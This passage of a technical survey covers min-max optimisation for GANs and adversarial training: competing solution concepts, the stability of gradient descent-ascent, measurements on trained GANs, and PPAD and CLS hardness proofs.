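Restarting the perturbation for each image may matter less than confining it to a small domain. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" adversarial training, which updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time and carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next. Apart from using the sign of the gradient and clipping the perturbation, this is simultaneous GDA. It still reached 46.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network. Each step of the perturbation is as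 long as the whole budget, so two steps can take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other while the weights barely change, whereas a GAN's discriminator isn't confined to a comparably small range.

Language models lack this small domain too, because text is discrete and an attacker cannot shift a word by 8/255. Some researchers search for adversarial prompts and train on them. Others take gradient steps on the vectors that represent the text inside the network. This restores a bounded, continuous inner problem, but a perturbed vector may not correspond to any text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts Latorre and colleagues' combined gradients to language tasks by using a finite set of adversarial examples for each input. This protects against the examples in the set but gives no guarantee about prompts outside it.

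## What counts as a solution, and what trained GANs reach

Without convexity and concavity, a stationary point need not be a saddle point or solve the min-max problem, so researchers have had to decide which kind of point a training algorithm should find.

### Five notions of a solution

A global min-max solution solves the problem exactly as written. It is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which x\* minimises φ(x), the largest value of f(x, y) over all y, and y\* maximises f(x\*, y). At least one such pair exists if f is continuous and both sets are closed and bounded.

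The gradients at a global solution need not be zero, however. For f = (x − y)² on [−1, 1], the global solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1). At (0, 1) the gradient in x is −2, so increasing x would lower f if y stayed fixed. But the maximising y would then be −1, which would raise f above 1. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) show in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that gradients can also be nonzero at global solutions away from any boundary. For f = 0.2xy − cos y with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 2π, the global solutions are (0, π) and (0, −π), where the slope in x is 0.63 and −0.63. In ordinary minimisation of a smooth function, a global minimum inside the domain always has zero gradient.

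At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by a small change of its own variable. Both gradients are then zero. If x minimizes f, y maximizes it, and each is a single variable, the second derivatives must also satisfy f_xx ≥ 0 and f_yy ≤ 0. A stationary point where both inequalities are strict is always a local Nash equilibrium, whatever the mixed derivative f_xy is. This notion suits games in which the players move simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice. Some simple functions have no local Nash equilibrium. For f = sin(x + y), f_xx and f_yy are equal everywhere, so every stationary point is either a maximum in both variables or a minimum in both, and one of the players can gain by moving.

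GANs and adversarial training have an order of play, because the discriminator judges a given generator and the attacker perturbs images for a given classifier. Jin and colleagues therefore defined the local minimax point. At such a point, y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y), and for every small enough ε, x\* is a local minimum of

$$g_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{|y' - y^*| \le \varepsilon} f(x, y').$$

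This judges each small move of x after y has made its best nearby reply. Suppose f_yy < 0 and x moves by a small amount dx. The best reply is dy = −(f_xy/f_yy) dx, and f changes by half of (f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy) dx². A stationary point is therefore a local minimax point if

$$f_{yy} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_{xx} - f_{xy}\, f_{yy}^{-1} f_{yx} > 0.$$

With many variables, the same formula holds for matrices, with "negative definite" and "positive definite" replacing "negative" and "positive". Since f_yy is negative, the coupling between the players adds to x's curvature, so x can be at a maximum of its own loss and still pass the test.

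Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. The function sin(x + y) has local minimax points although it has no local Nash equilibrium. They include the whole line x + y = π/2, where a small change in y can offset any small change in x and return f to 1. Some functions have no local minimax points either. Jin and colleagues prove that y² − 2xy has none on [−1, 1], and (x − y)² has none there for the same reason. In both cases, the local maxima in y are at the ends of the interval, and moving x towards the end where y is always lowers f, until that end is no longer a maximum. A global solution is certain to be a local minimax point if f is strongly concave in y near its local maxima and all those maxima are equally high.

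Evtushenko proposed a similar definition in 1974, but whether a point satisfies it can depend on values of f far from that point. In 2019 Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff independently defined the "differential Stackelberg equilibrium", which is the same as a local minimax point when the inequalities above are strict.

The remaining two notions concern the training dynamics. At a locally stable stationary point, the game Jacobian's eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so training returns to the point after a small disturbance. An algorithm can settle at such a point whether or not it is a desirable solution. A plain stationary point only requires the gradients to be zero.

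### One quadratic, tested against each notion

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Nash and minimax notions with

$$f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$$

at (0, 0). Both gradients are zero there, and both f_xx and f_yy equal −2. So y is at a maximum, as it should be, but x is at a maximum as well. With y fixed at 0, f is −x², and x gains by moving in either direction. The origin is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium.

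If y is chosen after x, the best choice is y = 2.5x. Substituting this gives −x² + 12.5x² − 6.25x² = 5.25x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. Jiang and Chen (2022), in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, work through the same function with both variables in [−1, 1]. For |x| up to 0.4, φ(x) is 5.25x². Beyond that, the best y is an endpoint of its interval and φ(x) is −x² + 5|x| − 1, which is still positive, so the origin is also a global solution. The order of play matters even in a tiny neighbourhood, because if both variables stay within δ of zero, the min-max value is 0 and the max-min value is −δ².

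Gradient descent-ascent with infinitesimal steps and equal speeds does not find this solution. The game Jacobian has eigenvalues of about ±4.58i, and the pair travels round an ellipse about one and a half times as long as it is wide. Simultaneous finite steps spiral outwards. Now let y move γ times as fast as x:

$$J_\gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 2/\gamma & -5/\gamma \\ 5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues add to 2/γ − 2 and multiply to 21/γ, so both have negative real parts exactly when γ is above 1. If x is the faster player, the pair spirals away. With γ = 2, the eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 3.2i, which gives an inward spiral. Above γ ≈ 23 the rotation disappears. For very large γ the eigenvalues approach −2 and −10.5/γ, so y settles almost immediately at its best reply while x slowly descends the curve 5.25x².

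Other small functions, again at (0, 0), fail or pass in different combinations.

| f(x, y) | Local Nash | Local minimax | Stable at equal speeds | Stable when y is much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xy | yes | yes | no, circles | no, circles |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | no | yes | no, circles | yes |
| −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x² + 2xy + y²/2 | no | no | yes | no |

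In the last row, y is at a local minimum, the worst reply in its neighbourhood. GDA still converges there when both players move at equal speeds, because the curvature in x damps the motion of both. Once y moves more than twice as fast as x, the damping is too weak and the point becomes unstable.

### Where gradient descent-ascent can settle

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, studied GDA with equal step sizes. They proved that it avoids unstable stationary points from almost every starting position if the steps are small and the gradients do not change too abruptly. They also proved that local Nash equilibria are stable, apart from borderline cases such as xy, where some eigenvalue has zero real part. But GDA can also be stable at points that are not local Nash equilibria, as in their example in the fourth row of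 the table. The eigenvalues there are −0.2 and −0.55, so GDA approaches the point without rotating around it.

Optimistic GDA, a variant that steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, has a larger set of stable points than plain GDA. It converges to the origin on xy, but also on x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, where the origin is a local minimum in y instead of the required maximum.

Daskalakis and Panageas tested how often this matters by running both methods from 10,000 random starts on a polynomial in two variables with several kinds of stationary point. GDA reached the one local Nash equilibrium in 78% of runs and a stable point of another kind in 19%. Optimistic GDA reached the Nash equilibrium in 35.4% and one of two other points in 54.8%. In a second test with ten variables, though, optimistic GDA reached a planted local Nash equilibrium in 87% of runs, against 79.3% for GDA.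 Whether a method that prevents circling also leads to better points therefore depends on the function.

Some of the extra stable points that looked like failures of the algorithm in 2018, including the one in the fourth row, fit the later definition of local minimax points. Jin and colleagues proved that as γ goes to infinity, the stable points of GDA become exactly the local minimax points, except for stationary points where f_yy is degenerate, meaning that f has no curvature along some direction of y. No single γ works for every function, because for any given γ they construct a function with a local minimax point that stays unstable unless y moves more than twice as fast as it does at that γ.

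Much of GAN training may fall under the degenerate exception, where the theorem does not determine what happens. In the Dirac-GAN, f_yy is zero at the equilibrium and the eigenvalues stay imaginary for every γ, which agrees with what Mescheder and colleagues found when they gave the two players different learning rates. A large discriminator probably also has directions in weight space that barely change its output.

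### GANs with no Nash equilibrium

A GAN has a Nash equilibrium if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, because that generator and a constant discriminator form an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, regard this as the less interesting case. Training uses a finite set of examples, and a generator that reproduced them exactly would only have memorised them. Developers also restrict their networks, for example by limiting how much a layer can stretch its input.

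Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that such restrictions can remove the equilibrium. Take data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and a generator that multiplies standard normal noise by a weight of size at most 1 and then adds a shift. The best it can do is to use weight 1 and shift 0, which leaves its samples too tightly packed. The best discriminator against it has the logit

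$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(u)}{p_g(u)} = -0.693 + 0.375\,u^2,$$

which rates points as more likely to be real the farther they lie from 0. The generator cannot spread out, but it can shift all its samples to one side. A shift of 1 raises the average logit from −0.318 to 0.057 and lowers the generator's loss. The best generator therefore gains by moving, as long as the discriminator stays fixed. If the discriminator replies, the shift is a mistake. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that this game has no Nash equilibrium at all, under the original loss and many related ones, and they prove similar results for Wasserstein GANs.

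Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the direction of the mismatch. If the data have standard deviation 0.5 and the generator's weight must be at least 1, the best discriminator's logit is 0.693 − 1.5u². This peaks at u = 0, so the generator gains nothing by shifting its output. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that in this reversed case the Wasserstein versions do have a Nash equilibrium, at the best generator. These results don't show which case a real image GAN resembles.

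To test that, they trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on photographs of celebrities, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not fall. In all six experiments it immediately fell rapidly, and the images lost all their quality. This is good evidence that the networks were not at a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't show that the networks were at any other kind of equilibrium, since the loss would also fall if training had been circling when it stopped.

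As a replacement, Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed the proximal equilibrium. It lets the discriminator reply to the generator's move, but charges it for the distance it travels:

$$V_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\ V(G, \tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

A λ-proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. When λ = 0, the reply is unpenalised and the equilibrium is a global min-max solution. As λ tends to infinity, the reply becomes impossible and only Nash equilibria of the original game remain. Raising λ can only remove solutions. For −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, the value after a penalised reply is (25/(4 + 2λ) − 1)x², so the origin is a λ-proximal equilibrium only for λ up to 10.5. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) uses this range of equilibria to judge whether a GAN has converged.

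For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that, under some conditions, the best generator belongs to a proximal equilibrium, with distance measured by how much the discriminators' slopes differ on the data. They then repeated the freezing experiment with λ = 0.1, letting the discriminator take 50 optimiser steps from its frozen position in response to the generator. This time the loss barely changed and the images kept their quality. But this test is much easier to pass than the first, because a small λ lets the discriminator adjust to the generator's changes, much as it does in ordinary training.

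Training directly on the proximal objective raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 for every network tested, for instance from 4.16 to 4.56 for a small Wasserstein GAN. This method used 20 discriminator steps per generator update, compared with five in the ordinary runs. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps, as in the experiments with unrolled GANs.

### Adversaries with limited computation

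Another response is to restrict the maximising player. Nobody can compute the exact maximum over a large network's weights, so a solution might only need to hold up against weights that an algorithm could find.

*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) restricts y to paths that start from its current position and along which f is either rising or curving upwards. If f(x, y) has two hills in y and the path starts on the lower one, y cannot cross the valley to the higher one. The minimising player chooses x to lower the highest value that such paths can reach. This value can jump as x changes, so the definition averages it over small random changes of x. Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that an approximate equilibrium of this kind exists for every bounded f whose second derivatives do not change too fast, a class that includes sin(x + y). Their algorithm finds one from any starting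 point. When f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the result agrees with the ordinary solution.

Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020), in *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization*, developed a version that needs only gradients, and report stable GAN training without mode collapse. But Mangoubi and Vishnoi point out that, without conditions on second derivatives, the definition also admits points where both players are at a local minimum.

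Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, go further and write the adversary's algorithm into the objective. Let A(x) be the y that the algorithm returns when it starts afresh against x. The problem becomes minimising f(x, A(x)), or the largest of these values if the adversary can choose among several algorithms. For f = xy, if y starts at 0 and takes K gradient steps of size η, it ends at Kηx. The objective is then Kηx², and x descends to 0. The unrolled objective for this game has an extra term, xy, because it starts from the discriminator's current position. For f = −x² + 5xy − y², even one step of size 0.1 from y = 0 changes the objective from −x² to 1.25x². Ten steps bring it to 5.18x², close to the 5.25x² given by maximising exactly over y.

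Only one player is now left to optimise, so training makes steady progress and cannot cycle. Fiez and colleagues prove that if the adversary's output changes smoothly with x, training reaches an approximate stationary point in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁴ for accuracy ε.

These proposals obtain existence and convergence by weakening the opponent, so their solutions may not hold up against a stronger one. A similar failure in adversarial training is catastrophic overfitting, in which classifiers trained against a one-step attack fail against a stronger attack. GANs face no attacker after training, but a discriminator that starts afresh and takes only a few steps will probably miss defects that a well-trained one would catch.

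### Measurements on trained networks

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues tested whether real GANs rotate as the toy games do, and whether they end at local Nash equilibria. They trained GANs with each of two losses, the non-saturating loss and the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, on three datasets. For a mixture of two normal distributions on a line, the generator and discriminator each had one hidden layer of 100 units. The MNIST GAN was convolutional, and the CIFAR-10 GAN used a deeper residual network.

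Their first measurement, the path-angle, needs only gradients. They take a straight line in weight space from the networks' random starting weights to their trained weights, and continue it a little beyond. At each point on the line, they compute the cosine of the angle between the line and the game vector field. If the trained point purely attracts, the field points forwards before it and backwards after it, so the cosine switches from 1 to −1. If the motion is pure rotation, the field is at right angles to the line almost everywhere, so the cosine is near 0 except for a bump close to the trained weights. The bump appears because the trained weights never lie exactly on the equilibrium, so the line passes slightly to one side of it, where the circling motion runs along the line.

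The bump appeared with both losses on all three datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it came with a change of sign, which indicates both attraction and rotation. One other setting had a bump but no change of sign, as in nearly pure rotation.

Berard and colleagues also measured the game Jacobian's eigenvalues at the trained weights. These had large imaginary parts, which confirms the rotation. They clustered near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss and spread further to the stable side with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty. The researchers suggest that this difference could explain why the Wasserstein loss performed slightly better. That fits the step-size limit for the toy games, where eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis force very small steps. On the mixture data, plain gradient descent did not settle, while the extragradient method reached a small gradient.

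Finally, they computed the curvature of each player's own loss. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither loss curves downward in any direction. The Hessian of the generator's loss had clearly negative eigenvalues in every setting, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, yet it still produced good samples by the usual scores. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its own loss.

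A generator can stay at such a point because the discriminator moves whenever the generator does. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a fixed saddle, but it stays near the centre of one that rotates fast enough, because the downhill direction keeps turning into an uphill one. They construct a game with two generator weights and one discriminator weight that behaves this way. Its eigenvalues, about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, all have negative real parts, even though the generator could lower its loss directly if the discriminator stayed fixed.

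The evidence that trained GANs are not at local Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are at stable points. One strongly negative eigenvalue rules out a local Nash equilibrium, and Berard and colleagues found several. Stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to lie on the stable side, but limited computing power meant they could compute only the largest ones. They could therefore have missed a small unstable eigenvalue, which would cause a slow drift. Some endpoints were visibly unstable, including one that the Adam optimiser reached on CIFAR-10. The unstable endpoints they kept in the main comparison performed about as well as the stable ones. They also chose endpoints with good scores, so their measurements provide little evidence about failed runs. Their networks were small by later standards.

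With the non-saturating loss, the game is not zero-sum, and Berard and colleagues note that even a strict Nash equilibrium can be unstable in such games. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise x²/2 + 2xy and the other chooses y to minimise y²/2 + 2xy. At (0, 0) neither player can gain by moving alone, but the gradient dynamics have eigenvalues −3 and 1, and the positive eigenvalue means that small deviations can grow. So with the loss that most people use, training might not stay at a local Nash equilibrium even if it reached one.

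Both views have persisted. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020), which also studies the curvature of the two losses, treats local Nash equilibria as the best that gradient training can be expected to find. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* analyses convergence through the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian, which tests stability without requiring either player to be at an optimum of its own loss.

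### Is Nash equilibrium the wrong target for GANs?

The best argument against the Nash target is that people keep the generator after training and usually discard the discriminator. They therefore need the generator's distribution to be close to the data, and the min-max order measures this closeness by evaluating each generator against its best discriminator. A Nash equilibrium also requires that the generator be unable to improve against one fixed discriminator, which doesn't matter after training. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's example, the best available generator does not meet this extra requirement.

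The measurements show only that a GAN can perform well without reaching a local Nash equilibrium. They can't establish whether a Nash equilibrium would perform worse, because the experiments had none to compare. Berard and colleagues leave open whether a well-performing Nash equilibrium exists for such networks.

This also doesn't mean that trained GANs reach local minimax points. Such a point requires the discriminator to be at a local optimum of its own loss, and on CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss it was not. The theorem by Jin and colleagues also assumes that the discriminator moves much faster than the generator, but in Berard and colleagues' MNIST runs with the non-saturating loss, the generator's learning rate was four times the discriminator's.

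That leaves the locally stable stationary point as the notion closest to what was observed, but it is a poor definition of success. The last function in the table has a stable point where y is the worst available reply, and a collapsed generator might be stable too. A more informative measurement would be the curvature of the generator's loss after the discriminator has replied, f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx. Berard and colleagues measured each player's curvature with the other held fixed. This can rule out a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether a generator at a saddle point would still gain by moving once the discriminator had replied.

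## Proofs that the general problem is hard

Gradient descent-ascent fails on some very simple functions, but a better algorithm might still succeed on every smooth function. Hardness proofs address this possibility because they apply to every algorithm.

Such a proof is usually a reduction. Researchers take an old problem that nobody can solve quickly and show how to rewrite any instance of it as an instance of the new problem, so that a solution to the new instance gives a solution to the old one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. This worst-case result rules out a fast algorithm that works on every instance, but typical instances may still be easy.

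### NP, PPAD and CLS

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". An example is deciding whether any setting of some true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

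PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. In the standard example, End-of-the-Line, there might be 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. A short program computes the next and previous node for any node. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the given path has to end somewhere. Following the arrows will eventually reach that end, but the path may have around 10³⁰ nodes, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

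A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to End-of-the-Line, PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. So is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map from a box to itself, although Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists.

CLS, short for continuous local search, is a smaller class inside PPAD. Its version of End-of-the-Line also gives every node a potential, a number that rises along each arrow. The potential rules out loops and measures the progress made at each step. Gradient descent has such a potential, since the function value falls at every step if the steps are small enough. Researchers believe that PPAD is strictly larger than CLS, so PPAD-hardness is the stronger result.

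### Approximate local solutions

Daskalakis and colleagues were the first to place nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems in these classes. They allow a tolerance ε in the value of f and a distance δ over which each player may move. A permitted pair (x\*, y\*) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max solution if

$$f(x^*, y^*) < f(x, y^*) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*, y^*) > f(x^*, y) - \varepsilon$$

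for every permitted x within δ of x\* and every permitted y within δ of y\*. In other words, neither player can gain as much as ε by moving alone over a distance of at most δ.

The difficulty depends on how δ compares with the steepest slope G of f and the fastest rate L at which its gradient changes. For (x − y)² on [0, 1], G is about 2.83 and L is 4.

| Size of δ | In general | For (x − y)² with ε = 0.01 |
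|---|---|---|
| Below ε/G | Every point is a solution | δ below 0.0035 |
| Below √(2ε/L) | A solution always exists | δ below 0.071 |
| As wide as the domain | There may be no solution | none at δ = 1 |

Even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard when δ is as wide as the domain. The example has no solution because the gap between its max-min value of 0 and its min-max value of 0.25 is too large for a tolerance of 0.01.

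When δ is below √(2ε/L), Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an approximate local min-max point exists. Taking a GDA step and then moving any point that has left the domain back to the nearest permitted point is a continuous map from the domain to itself, so it has a fixed point. There, each player's gradient is zero or the boundary blocks its step. Neither player can gain more than Lδ²/2, which is less than ε, by moving at most δ from that point.

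This makes the definition very permissive. The point (0.5, 0.5) qualifies for δ = 0.07, even though y is at a minimum of f there, not a maximum. Proving hardness for such a weak target gives a stronger result, because an algorithm that cannot find even these points cannot be relied on to find better ones.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an (ε, δ)-local solution in this range is PPAD-complete. The hardness holds for δ of at least √(ε/L), even when G, L, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the number of variables d. They also proved that any algorithm that can access f only by querying its value and gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, G, L and 1/ε. Unlike the PPAD result, this bound does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

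Ordinary minimisation is far easier. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1 and L = 1. Each gradient step of size 1 that moves the point by at least ε lowers f by at least ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. For ε = 0.01, gradient descent therefore needs at most 20,000 steps to reach a point where the next step would be shorter than ε, however many variables f has.

Daskalakis and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing long paths along which the players take turns to improve. If both players minimise and each move lowers f by 2, f has fallen by 2,000 after 1,000 moves, so its value shows how far along the path the players are. If one player lowers f by 2 and the other raises it by 2, f can alternate between the same two values along the whole path, and the path can even close into a loop. This makes it possible to hide a solution at the end of a long path, because the values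 of f along the way don't show how close it is.

### Constraints that tie the players together

The 2020 proof restricted the players to pairs in which x and y were close together, so the values open to one player depended on the other's choice. This is called a coupled constraint. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that makes its role clear. Take any smooth map F that assigns a direction to each point, and let

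$$f(x, y) = (x - y)^\top F(x).$$

The gradient in y is −F(x), so y moves along −F. The gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. If the constraint keeps x close to y, that term is small and x also moves along −F. The pair therefore follows −F, and F can be any field, including one that rotates. Minimisation follows a gradient field, which is much more restricted, so the same construction does not make it hard. Finding a point where the players stop moving is PPAD-hard even when F is linear, in which case f is quadratic in x and linear in y. This proof also lowered the δ at which hardness is known to begin from about d³⁰ε/G to about √d·ε/G, which is much closer to the range where every point is a solution.

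The function f is linear, and therefore concave, in y. If each player has its own constraints, known algorithms find approximate stationary points of such functions in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The hardness therefore came from constraints that link the players' choices. The same paper shows that if y must equal x while x may move freely, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear f, which is convex-concave.

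GANs and adversarial training have no such tie. The weights available to a GAN's discriminator do not depend on the generator's weights, and the limit on the perturbation in adversarial training does not depend on the classifier. The 2020 theorem therefore left open whether problems like these were hard.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) replaced the constraint with symmetry. It considers functions with f(x, y) = −f(y, x), so swapping the players reverses the sign. If both players start at the same point and follow the same update rule, their positions remain equal at every step. The paper shows that finding a stationary point with x = y is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic functions. So simultaneous GDA, or any other method that treats the players identically, cannot always reach a stationary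 point in polynomial time unless PPAD-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. This result does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that treats the players differently.

### Hardness with separate constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the main question by proving that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each variable can take any value in [0, 1] regardless of the others.

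The obstacle had been that it is hard to make one player copy the other in a zero-sum game, because if x gains by moving closer to y, then y gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni got round this by combining two PPAD-hard problems so that any stationary point gives a solution to one of them. They encode in f a logical circuit with feedback loops, representing each bit by the distance between a group of x variables and the matching y variables. A large distance means 1 and a small distance means 0. At a stationary point, either all the bits obey the circuit, which solves the circuit problem, or some distance is small where it should be large. If a distance is too small, x and y are nearly equal there, and the terms of f for that bit ensure that x solves the other problem, a linear version of the fixed-point problem for F.

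If PPAD is larger than CLS, GDA cannot have an easily computed potential like the function that gradient descent decreases. This fits the cycling in the toy games.

The February result concerns functions given to the algorithm as explicit circuits, and it assumes that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption for algorithms that can only query f and its gradient. They added to the circuit a gate whose behaviour the algorithm can discover only by querying it. Any algorithm then needs a number of queries exponential in d, even when 1/ε is only polynomial in d and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries.

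Two papers from June 2026 showed that the problem with separate constraints is hard even for quadratics, whereas the earlier proofs had all used more complicated functions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness even when each variable appears in at most three terms and no variable is squared. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proved PPAD-completeness for quadratics, starting from games between two teams.

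Without constraints, finding a stationary point of a quadratic only requires solving a system of linear equations, because the gradient is linear. Box constraints make the problem hard because each variable may be at 0, at 1 or in between, and the linear equations depend on which of these holds. With 50 variables there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³. The same constraints cause much less difficulty in minimisation, since gradient descent can lower f until it reaches an approximate stationary point.

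These constructions need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studies the smallest case, in which x and y are single numbers in [0, 1]. The proof draws paths on a fine grid and shapes f so that approximate fixed points of GDA occur only at path ends that solve the original problem. The paths run only right and up, which supplies the potential that CLS requires. This shows that the two-variable problem is CLS-hard, but the paper does not settle whether it is also PPAD-hard.

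The two-variable result rules out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of correct digits, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε. But a search over a fine enough grid always succeeds with about 1/ε² queries, so two-variable problems do not require the exponential number of queries needed in high dimensions.

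### Algorithms that cannot settle

A different set of proofs concerns where algorithms end up, however long they run. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied a large family that includes GDA, alternating GDA, extragradient and optimistic methods, with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink towards zero. In the long run, all of them follow the same continuous motion along the game vector field. Methods that behave differently on f = xy can therefore fail in the same way on a slightly different function, such as

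$$f(x, y) = xy + 0.01\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right).$$

The continuous motion is dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + 0.01(y − y³), so half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 0.01(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate over a circle of radius r is 0.01(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive for r² below 4/3 and negative above it. The pair therefore spirals outwards from near the origin and inwards from far away, until it circles at a radius of about 1.15. Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor because it draws the algorithm in but contains no stationary point. In their tests, fixed step sizes and adaptive methods such as Adam did not solve the problem either.

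Another example, f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y) with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6, has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4). An unstable cycle surrounds the point and repels any path that approaches from outside. Hsieh and colleagues describe this point as desirable, but the second derivative of f in y is about 0.37 there, so f has a local minimum in y instead of a maximum. The example therefore shows that a stable point can be nearly impossible to reach, but not that the algorithms miss a good solution.

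Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, asks whether any algorithm can avoid such failures. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and almost never ends at a strict maximum, where every player could improve by moving in any direction. He constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit far from the origin and the only stationary point is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm has nowhere to stop in this game, so it must either cycle forever or diverge to infinite losses. No quantity can therefore measure progress in all such games the way the loss does for gradient descent.

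This game is not quite a min-max problem. The interaction between the players is zero-sum, but each also has a loss term of its own. In a zero-sum game the two losses cannot both grow without limit, because one is the negative of the other. For the zero-sum case, Letcher proves a narrower result about

$$f(x, y) = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4.$$

The game's only stationary point is the origin, where both players are at their worst. With small enough learning rates, alternating GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and several other methods stay bounded but almost never converge.

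Algorithms can fail even when a good stationary point exists. Letcher also constructs games whose only stationary point is a strict minimum for both players but attracts paths only from a tiny region. For any fixed way of choosing the starting weights, that region can be small enough that a reasonable algorithm almost always misses it.

The zero-sum example and the first example from Hsieh and colleagues both have exact min-max solutions at x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1. The slope in x at these points is 1 or −1, so a method that stops only at stationary points cannot stop there. If y were set to its best reply before each small step of x, x would move towards 0. Letcher's impossibility result therefore depends partly on requiring the algorithm to stop only where both gradients are zero, a condition that exact min-max solutions need not meet.

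### Worst cases and trained networks

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason GANs are difficult to train than nonconvexity alone. The proofs do not establish this. The Dirac-GAN has only two weights and an obvious solution, yet GDA still circles it, so the failure there comes from the algorithm. Computational hardness may add to such problems in large networks, but it isn't needed to explain the rotation.

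The functions in the proofs are also built to encode a circuit or a long path. The quadratic results show that a simple formula can do this, but its coefficients still have to be chosen carefully. A GAN's objective comes from images and a network design, and none of these proofs shows that such objectives contain hard instances. Hsieh et al. and Letcher both say it is an open question whether their cycles occur in GANs.

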